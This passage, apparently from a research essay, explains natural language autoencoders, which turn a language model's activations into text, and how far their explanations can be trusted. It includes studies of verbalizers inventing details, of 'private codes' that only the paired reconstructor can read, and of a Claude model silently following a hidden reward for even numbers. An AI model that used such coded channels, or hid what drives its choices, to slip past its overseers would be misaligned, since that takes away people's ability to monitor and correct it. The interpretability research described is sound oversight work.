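3. The verbalizer writes its explanation, one token at a time.
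4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, processes the explanation. A final linear step converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original.

The verbalizer never receives the text itself. Whatever its explanation says about a dog must come from that one activation or from a guess.

Training aims to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

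loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The four-number activations from the comparison of brains and models show what this measure rewards. In order, the numbers stand for "dog", "man", the biter (0.2 for the dog, −0.2 for the man) and the passive (1 or 0). Take the original, the swap and the passive version of each. Their average is (1, 1, 0, 0.5), and each of the four is at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29 from it. (Real NLAs first scale every activation to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

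| What the explanation states | Reconstruction of "The dog bit the man" | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog, a man and a bite | (1, 1, 0, 0.5) | 0.29 | 0 |
| The same, and who did the biting | (1, 1, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| The same, and whether the sentence is passive | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| All of these | (1, 1, 0.2, 0) | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that leaves out who bit whom can therefore score 0.86, while one that leaves out the grammar scores 0.14. A human reader would care more about who bit whom. Nobody knows whether the imbalance is this large in real activations, but in the models that Denning and colleagues studied, swapping the roles changed the activation less than switching to the passive did.

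### How the two halves learn

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off many texts at random points, save the activation of the last token before each cut, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to write a short summary of the text up to the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

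From then on, the verbalizer has no model summaries to imitate. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a reward for what works. In the NLAs for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into an activation, and explanations whose reconstructions have smaller errors become more likely. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, and the error can't flow back through them to its weights. The reconstructor is easier to train because it has an explanation as input and the original activation as the target. It learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared error.

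The loss does not require readable English, so the two halves of the autoencoder could develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. They saw no such collapse in the runs with a warm start, though the writing steadily got worse.

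The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. The model card for a smaller released verbalizer, Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text used in training. Whether these scores show that the explanations are true is a separate question.

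Chalnev arrived at nearly the same method independently. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, he trains one model to turn activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B into text and another to turn the text back into activations, also with reinforcement learning and a penalty for drifting. For the warm-up, he used questions about activations and the prediction of nearby words instead of summaries. In a test on 1,000 activations, 95.7% of the reconstructions were closer to their own original than to any of the other 999. But the descriptions were often wrong. In a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" was about a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev thinks his model's outputs are mostly guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

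### A different task from the reader's

One of the texts Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the warm start is about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, under the Joseon dynasty. It breaks off partway through the word "Joseon". A person summarizing the passage would probably mention that the arrested officials escaped immediate execution because the War Minister asked for the other ministers to be consulted. Claude Opus 4.5's summary leaves this out. Its first and last points are both that the unfinished dynasty name needs completing. In between, it mentions the story's move to the next day's cabinet meeting, the formal chronicle style, and that some quoted dialogue may follow.

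Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Opus 4.5 to imagine a language model processing a text and to list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. The suggested features included unclosed brackets, unfinished lists and genre conventions, as well as the text's meaning. The verbalizer was first trained on these summaries, so it learned to describe a text from the point of view of someone about to continue it. The researchers report that the summaries' style persists through later training, and they acknowledge that the summaries introduce biases they haven't studied carefully.

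Explanations from the finished NLAs are similar. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe three usual parts: the kind of document, an interpretation of the surrounding words, and a comment on the current token and what may follow it. In one example, from a film review, the explanation contains a guess that the text is a quiz or a writing exercise about a film or television show, the quoted words "a mix of smiles and", and a prediction that the next word will be "tears". A person would more likely say whether the reviewer enjoyed the film.

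A reader gives one account of a whole passage, whereas an NLA describes the state at one token and one layer, so "The dog bit the man." yields six explanations. Even a perfect explanation at "bit" couldn't report who was bitten, because "the man" comes later, so the fairest comparison uses the explanation at the full stop. Chalnev noticed that his descriptions at full stops often resembled a summary of the sentence, while those at other tokens mostly reflected the words just before. The verbalizer also picks its words partly at random, so it can produce different explanations of the same activation.

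A person and an NLA would therefore usually describe the same passage differently, even if the model behind the NLA represented the passage exactly as the person did, because their descriptions answer different questions. A person who had to predict the next sentence might well mention the genre and the unfinished word too.

### Right themes, wrong names

It is more serious when an explanation is wrong about what it is meant to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on a range of texts and used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split each explanation into separate claims and check them against the text. Although the checker makes some mistakes, claims about a text's theme were clearly true more often than claims about its details.

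One explanation of a text about Korean historical records correctly placed the subject in the Joseon dynasty but wrongly claimed that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. These are the dynasty's real annals, so such a text might plausibly have cited them. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes one exception, in which an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a conversation about a rhyme, although nothing like it had appeared there. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and checking any important finding by other methods.

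The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so a reader can filter out some of the false claims by comparing explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to train NLAs to stop inventing details. They built NLAs for Qwen3-8B and added a reward for claims that a judge model could verify and a penalty for claims it found to be false. When they applied this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vaguer. For example, one text announces an event by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The NLA trained with the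 extra reward named no university and described only an academic event, probably at a university, related to Korean language or culture. Applying the reward only in the last 50 of 550 rounds made the claims more accurate without making them much vaguer.

The dog sentences all share a theme, so getting the theme right is weak evidence that a model has read a text as a person would. The sentences in a minimal pair differ in details such as which person is involved, how many there are, or who did what to whom, and explanations tend to get this kind of detail wrong.

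### What the explanations add to the model's own answers

Explanations can also contain correct information that the model fails to give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with three properties of a text's author that the text doesn't state:

- the author's age group, from 901 blog posts;
- the period of writing, from 996 prose excerpts dating from 1700 to 1920;
- the author's first language, out of nine, from 849 essays in English.

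Qwen3-8B had to name each property in response to 32 different wordings of the question. It received either the document or only explanations of its own activations at four to eight random places in the document. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

A model can therefore contain the same information as a person (the third grade of sameness) without giving the same answers (the first). Looking only at Qwen3-8B's answers would underestimate what its activations contain. In the study of word triplets by Linhardt and colleagues, the small models' activations also agreed with people better than the models' answers did. In a related finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned Russian as the user's supposed first language well before the model answered an English question in Russian.

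The explanations may add little for a strong reader, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B just from reading the documents. Qwen3-8B also had a lot of help in the comparison. It received eight explanations for each place in the document, 32 to 64 in all, written by a copy of itself trained specifically to describe texts. This copy, the verbalizer, may have inferred the century from signs of old-fashioned phrasing in the activation. The activation must contain those clues, because the verbalizer receives nothing else, but Qwen3-8B itself may not have inferred the century. Harding's criterion would also require that Qwen3-8B use the information, and the test doesn't show that it does.

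More training didn't always help. Accuracy on the period of writing rose early on and then fell, although the reconstructions went on improving.

No people took these tests. An experienced English teacher might well recognise that a Japanese speaker wrote an essay, but would be unlikely to mention it in a summary. So the autoencoder's explanations can leave out what a reader would mention first and include details that a reader would barely notice or would miss.

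### Could the verbalizer just be rewriting the text?

If an activation contains traces of the words just before it, a verbalizer could recover those words and write a sensible explanation of them. That explanation would be a second language model's comment on the text, and we would learn little from it about how the first model understood the text.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this text inversion. They tested activation oracles, which are close relatives of NLAs. An activation oracle also receives activations in place of words, but it answers a researcher's questions about them and has no reconstructor. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so text inversion is an obvious strategy. Jakkli and colleagues also describe a second problem. The oracle is a capable language model, so it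 can sometimes answer from its own knowledge without using the activations.

One experiment, reported in more detail in the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether an activation oracle uses the model's activations or just the text. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with something missing. In one pair, the complete problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. The researchers then picked out neutral phrases that occurred in the answers to both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. Since the phrases were the same but the problems differed, an oracle that used the activations should often have given different answers for the two versions. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases.

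These results are about activation oracles, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists text inversion among the reasons such tools are hard to evaluate. Text inversion is somewhat less of a concern for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLA explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and that the training texts were longer, so the verbalizer can't copy out the whole text, though it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

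The reconstructor may not need the whole text, though. Bazzani and Mossing trained one that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens reached about 0.8, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Copying the nearest words is evidently a good way to earn the reward. The ordinary NLA, which receives one activation, repeated only 2.8 consecutive tokens, but it may still have been paraphrasing the nearest words.

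Torrielli and colleagues offer the best evidence that an NLA can do more than rewrite the text. They took four openly available models with released NLAs and further trained three copies of each model, each to hint at a different secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They then asked the copies for the secret in prompts that contained none of the three words. To explain the activations, they used the original verbalizers, which had never been trained on these copies. At tokens where the text was identical for all three copies, the explanations named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's at most 2.8% of the time. Because the text was the same, the information that distinguished the copies must have come from the activations.

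This shows that explanations can go beyond the text, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The copies had learned to keep track of one word throughout a conversation, which probably makes it unusually prominent in their activations. The pool problems involved a much subtler difference. Recovering a word is also easier than recovering a relation between several. For the copy that was hiding "ship", one explanation gave "opposite of a boat" as a likely continuation. The subject was right but the relation was backwards, which is the same kind of mistake as confusing the dog with the man.

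### How to compare explanations with human summaries

None of these NLA studies compares the explanations with what people say about the same passages. Torrielli and colleagues used a language model as the judge and left human review to future work, and Bazzani and Mossing also relied on models. Two members of the original NLA team graded 186 explanations by hand, but only to check an automatic grader that looked for signs that Claude knew it was being tested.

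Comparing two descriptions directly requires a standard for when they agree. Entailment is a better standard than counting shared words, which fails for the reasons the dog sentences illustrate. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two descriptions have the same content if each entails the other. The explanations in this table are invented, and the human summary is "The dog bit the man."

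| Explanation | Does it entail the summary? | Does the summary entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The man was bitten by the dog. | Yes | Yes |
| An animal hurt a person. | No | Yes |
| The dog bit the man on the leg. | Yes | No |
| The man bit the dog. | No | No |

Testing entailment in both directions catches the two faults that Bazzani and Mossing had to trade off against each other. A vague explanation follows from the summary but doesn't entail it, and an explanation with an invented detail entails the summary but doesn't follow from it.

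A fair experiment could then run as follows:

1. Write new short passages about reversible events, each with a passive paraphrase, a negation and a version with the roles swapped.
2. Ask one group of people what each passage says, and a second group what they would use to predict the next sentence. The second question is close to the one in the NLA's warm start, so it shows how much of any mismatch comes from the task.
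3. Collect several explanations from the full stop of each passage, at a layer chosen in advance.
4. Have editors rewrite summaries and explanations as plain single statements, without adding or removing anything. Otherwise the judges could recognise an NLA by its style.
5. Ask a third group of people to judge entailment in both directions without knowing where each statement came from.

The results would need a noise ceiling, as ratings do, because people leave different things out of their summaries. The researchers should therefore also compare each person's summary with everyone else's. If two people's summaries entail each other for only 70% of the passages, and the autoencoder's explanations and a person's summaries do so for 65%, the autoencoder is doing about as well as a person.

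Each explanation should also be compared with the summaries of the swapped version. An explanation that fits "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" equally well matches the topic but should not count as describing the event. Comparing the summaries with explanations of unrelated passages would show how much agreement arises by chance.

Text inversion is harder to control for, because a verbalizer that recovered the passage perfectly would also match the human summaries perfectly. Some passages should therefore end in the same words but mean different things because of what came before, such as "The dog ran up to the man. It bit him." and "The snake slid up to the man. It bit him." An explanation at the final full stop needs more than the nearest words to name the right animal. The researchers could also give an ordinary language model only the last sentence and ask for the same kind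 of description. If its descriptions matched the human summaries as well as the NLA's did, the match would not be evidence about the activations.

A poor match would also be ambiguous, because the activation may contain information that the verbalizer leaves out. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B multiplications such as "4 * 7 =" and examined the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, the generated descriptions never contained the correct number, yet a probe on the same activations identified its first digit every time. The comparison with human readers therefore also needs a probe for who did the biting. If the probe succeeds where the explanation fails, the verbalizer has omitted the information, and the model may represent the event much as the reader does.

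## Does accurate reconstruction show that an explanation is true?

An explanation is not necessarily correct just because a reconstructor can rebuild most of an activation from it alone. The reconstructor only has to produce the right list of numbers, and it can use anything in the explanation that helps, true or not.

Whether an explanation is true also depends on what it is meant to describe. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes claims about the text, the activation and the model's processing. An explanation of the activation at the full stop of "The dog bit the man." could contain all three kinds of claim.

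| Claim | What would make it true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The text says that a dog bit a man | The text | Read the text |
| The activation carries the information that the dog did the biting | The activation | Test whether a probe can recover it |
| The model is using that information to work out who is hurt | The model's processing | Change the activation and see whether the answer changes |

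If a model misread the sentence, an accurate explanation of its activation would describe the text incorrectly. Most of the measurements below still check explanations against the text, because every other check requires looking inside the model.

### Picking out a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, argues that reconstruction can't support claims about what a state does. In their example, an explanation describes a state first as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first description identifies the state by giving the reconstructor its rough location in activation space. The second characterizes the state by describing what it does.

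If the first part of an explanation already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the second part won't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as much as the new words change the reconstruction. A false claim scores as well as a true one if its wording leads the reconstructor to the same region.

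Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The model's internal representation of Texas could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from either phrase, both descriptions would get the same score. (A real reconstructor would produce slightly different activations from them.) But a reader could learn from the first description how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, while the nickname, though true of Texas, doesn't explain why Texas came up.

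We can distinguish these descriptions by intervening on the model, but not by using the reconstruction score. If Texas is the step between Dallas and Austin, then replacing it with California should produce the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that intervention has weaknesses. It takes a lot of work for each prompt, and the features in the Dallas experiment belonged to a substitute model that researchers had trained to imitate Haiku. But Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", so the experiment could still have exposed a wrong explanation.

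This argument shows what a reconstruction score could miss, but not how much it misses in practice. It is also about what a state does, whereas "the dog bit the man" is a claim about what a text says. Reconstruction should handle claims about the text more easily, because they are the kind that identify an activation.

### One false claim in an otherwise unchanged explanation

Denamganaï tested the easier case on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using one activation from near the end of each of 40 chatbot conversations. The reconstructor turned each explanation back into an activation, and Denamganaï used cosine similarity to compare these with the real activations.

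The explanations identified the correct activation out of all 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In a separate test, the right explanation did better than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons.

Another language model then rewrote the explanations so that one claim became false. One explanation said that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the false version changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". The original produced the closer reconstruction in 60.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), where chance is 50%. If reconstruction depended on the truth of each claim, the original should have done so nearly every time. The false versions were still enough to identify the right activation among 40 in 94.9% of cases.

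The false claim increased the reconstruction error only slightly. The table gives the average increase in the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation.

| Change to the explanation | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim true | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

On average, a true explanation in slightly different words increased the error about 30 times as much as a false one in nearly the same words.

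The 0.06 degrees comes from geometry. The original reconstructions already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Replacing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but at 87.8 degrees to the existing error, which is almost a right angle. Imagine standing 22 metres north of a flagpole. If you take a 1.6-metre step north, you are 23.6 metres away. If you step east instead, your distance is

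√(22² + 1.6²) = √486.56 ≈ 22.06 metres

so you are only 0.06 metres further from the pole. Angles of this size behave almost like distances on flat ground, which is why a movement of 1.6 degrees adds only about 0.06 degrees to the error.

A movement at a right angle goes neither towards the real activation nor away from it. The activations here have 3,584 dimensions, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. So we would expect roughly this angle if the change in wording were unrelated to the reconstruction's error.

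These results come from one NLA, and only 35 conversations contributed to the 60.2%. The test also treats the original explanation as true, although NLAs often invent details. If a conversation was about patents, changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and even a perfect reconstructor would not be expected to do better with the original. Some of the failure may therefore come from the verbalizer. There was also a hint that the reconstructor is sensitive to truth, because the original won only 48% to 51% of the time when Denamganaï swapped single words without deliberately making a claim false.

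### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a similar test on many more claims, also with a released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A language model replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and Dingeto counted the original claim as grounded if the reconstruction got worse by more than a set amount. A grounded claim is therefore one that the reconstruction depends on, whether or not the claim is true.

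The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for 4.2% of the 1,517 claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6%. So an explanation can score high even if very few of its specific claims affect the score.

Another model that Dingeto tried for the editing often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The figure of about 2% is still a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In one check, it detected only 28% of the time a topic that the activation was known to contain.

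To find out what the score does depend on, Dingeto altered whole explanations.

| Change to the whole explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The score holds up when the wording changes but not when the content words are removed, so Dingeto concludes that it reflects the gist of the text. The score also falls after shuffling, which suggests that the reconstructor doesn't treat an explanation as a plain list of words. But the score might not fall if "dog" and "man" changed places, because shuffling scrambles everything, while a role swap leaves a fluent sentence on the same subject.

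The details missing from an explanation may also be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist. Some details may become available only in later layers. Dingeto took 316 false claims where the true answer was a single token and checked whether the model's output step would rank that token in its top 50. It did so for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% at a later layer. A wrong detail in an explanation is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the text, since the model may hold the correct detail at another layer or token.

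### When a false word helps

In the tests so far, false claims mostly made no difference to the reconstruction. But Dingeto also found cases where the reconstruction relied on false claims, using small models trained on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing "mirror" with another object lowered the score by 0.11, while replacing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

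The word "mirror" was useful because the two halves of the NLA had trained together, and the reconstructor had learned what to infer from that word. Dingeto calls this a private code, and such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Similarly, two people who agree to say "mirror" when they mean "compass" will understand each other, but anyone else who hears them will be misled.

A code can be detected by testing the explanations on a different reconstructor. Dingeto trained an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. The reconstruction depended on coded claims 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, which they should have lost too if the independent reconstructor had just been worse at its job.

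Dingeto ran this comparison only in the artificial setting. For the released NLA that Denamganaï tested, an outside model reworded 60 explanations. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to an explanation from another conversation would. For the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly. These results make a code based on particular words unlikely. They don't fully rule out a code based on meanings, because a reconstructor that takes "mirror" to indicate a compass might treat the French word for mirror the same way.

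### Starting from false summaries

Another way to separate truth from reconstruction is to vary the summaries used in an NLA's warm start. In one experiment, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B the same way, except that Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one and deliberately false ones for the other. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude's false summary traced them to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

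After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the explanations of 1,000 new texts claim by claim, with partial credit for claims that were partly true.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

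The NLA that began with false summaries ended up reconstructing almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but true claims remained about eleven times as common in the ordinary one. Even there, true claims became rarer as the reconstructions improved. Readers can't tell from the FVE which of the two NLAs to believe, and neither deserves much trust on details.

The false summaries were partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. Those quotations may be enough for a good score. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the part of the summary that described the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, Claude's false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned, much as it learned to use "mirror". The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

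In a variation of the experiment, the researchers added the same sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage, to every summary. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 rounds, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. A false claim that changes with the text can help with reconstruction, so that reason for dropping it doesn't apply.

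The experiment used a fairly old and small model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the released configuration. An NLA for a larger model may produce a much higher share of true claims. Researchers would need to check those claims directly, because the reconstruction score stayed nearly the same even when the truth of the claims changed a lot.

### Do true claims contribute more than false ones?

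Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, found evidence that reconstruction depends partly on whether an explanation's claims are true. They deleted claims one at a time from explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

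Šekrst and Geld interpret the same result differently. They argue that if the score measured truth, all false claims should score alike, however close they are to the subject. Instead, the researchers found that true claims scored highest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld would expect this order if the score measured closeness to the right region of activation space, since true claims tend to be the closest. They add that a test that reliably favoured true claims should have made false ones rarer during training, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat.

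Their reading also helps reconcile this experiment with the results for flipped claims. Deleting a claim removes its subject as well as its details, so the reconstructor loses words that help it recover the activation. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" leaves most of the subject in place. An NLA can therefore depend on true claims for their topic and still be nearly insensitive to whether their details are right.

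### Editing an explanation to steer the model

The stronger defence of NLAs uses interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model was planning to finish the next one with "rabbit". The researchers tested this in four steps:

1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
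2. They passed the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor.
3. They subtracted the first reconstruction from the second, which gave a direction in activation space.
4. They added that direction to the model's real activation at the end of the line, and let the model continue.

With h as the real activation and d as the difference between the two reconstructions, the new activation is

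h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, and α sets how strong the push is. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This success is compatible with the finding that single edits barely change the reconstruction error. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes any error they share, and dividing the difference by its length, ‖d‖, removes the effect of its size. An edit that barely changes the score can therefore still give a direction that steers the model once the researchers scale it up.

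In the couplet, the push may simply have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse". The researchers designed a second experiment in which the edit didn't include the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward for even numbers did appear in the NLA's explanations.

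This time, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the situation before it chose a number.

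Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but think that calling it a "belief" is too strong. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and adding the direction could affect all of these in the same way. They also point out that the evidence came from steering the model and observing its answers. A false description that led to the same region would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

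Whether the state should be called a "belief" matters less for comparing people and models. If it carries the information that even numbers are rewarded and the model uses that information to choose, it is a representation in the sense used here. A more serious problem is that the steering may confirm only the edited explanation and not the original. If the verbalizer had been wrong and the model had no plan to write "rabbit", changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the false explanation could still have produced a direction that made the model write about a mouse. Some of the evidence for the original plan therefore has to come from elsewhere, and in this case an earlier study had found by other methods that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhyme in the same couplet.

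The two experiments do show that the reconstructor can turn some changes in wording into changes in activation that affect the model's behaviour roughly as a reader would expect. A high FVE alone would not have shown this connection between the language of the explanations and the model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld propose making this kind of check routine. A researcher would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, which should be marked as unverified. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim predicts. For the sentence about the dog, the edited claim would say that the man bit the dog. After steering, the model should answer that the dog needs a vet, and its answers about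 the rest of the passage should stay the same.

### Training the verbalizer on facts

Reconstruction doesn't reliably reward truth, but training can reward it separately. Bazzani and Mossing did this in the last rounds of training, and claims about the text became more accurate. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the text and four continuations written by Qwen3-8B, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. Specific claims that proved correct earned the most credit. The researchers scaled this reward to account for roughly half of the variation in the total reward.

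The judge couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalized them. The improvement therefore applies to the first row of the table at the start of this section, and the third row remains untested. A verbalizer that has learned to describe the text accurately may also make more careful claims about the model, but the results don't show this. A reader could easily give those claims more credit because the rest of the explanation is right.

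But the training also made the NLA less likely to report a concept that the researchers had added to the model's activations. One possible reason is that the text didn't mention the concept, so a judge who compares explanations with the text would tend to treat it as made up, even though it was in the activation.

The same problem could arise without any artificial change. If a model misread "The dog bit the man" and represented the man as the biter, a verbalizer would earn more reward by repeating what the text says than by correctly reporting the misreading. Its explanation would then match a human reader's summary even though the model had read the sentence differently.

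## Do people and models understand negation in the same way?

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its claim but leaves its topic and most of its words unchanged. "The dog bit the man" and "The dog did not bite the man" can't both be true, but they have the same participants in the same roles, so a system that tracked only topics and roles could treat them as equivalent. Negation also tests whether a system represents the same meaning in the same way when the wording changes, since "It is not the case that the dog bit the man" means the same as "The dog did not bite the man".

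Readers of a negated sentence may have to rule out one situation without knowing which alternative is real. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, give the example "Rachel did not bake the bread". Perhaps someone else baked it, or Rachel baked something else, or she only cut the bread.

### Which part of the sentence does "not" apply to?

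The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is called its scope, and sometimes the words alone don't determine it. "The committee did not approve the drug because of its price" has two readings:

1. The committee rejected the drug, and the price was the reason. Here "not" applies only to the approval.
2. The committee approved the drug, but for some other reason, such as its safety. Here "not" applies to the approval *because of the price*.

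(Strictly, the second reading denies only that the price led to approval, but people would rarely say this about a drug that the committee had turned down.)

| Question | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committee approve the drug? | No | Yes |
| Was the price the reason for its decision? | Yes | No |

Both readings have the same words in the same order, so a reader has to use context to choose between them. If the next sentence is "It approved the drug because it worked", only the second reading makes sense. A system that always attached "not" to the nearest verb would misread this sentence, even though it would interpret simple denials correctly.

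### How people read a negated sentence

Most experiments on people use simpler sentences. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people judged whether short statements were true. They studied a signal now called the N400, a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before, as "socks" does in "He spread the warm bread with socks". *Dogs Cannot Bark* uses a robin example to illustrate their result for negated sentences, and the table adds the affirmative versions.

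| Sentence | True or false | N400 at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird. | True | Smaller |
| A robin is a tree. | False | Larger |
| A robin is not a bird. | False | Smaller |
| A robin is not a tree. | True | Larger |

The signal depended on whether the two nouns belonged together, and adding "not" didn't change this. Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first understand the statement without the negation and then process the negation. This would also explain why people typically take longer to confirm a true negative sentence than to reject a false one.

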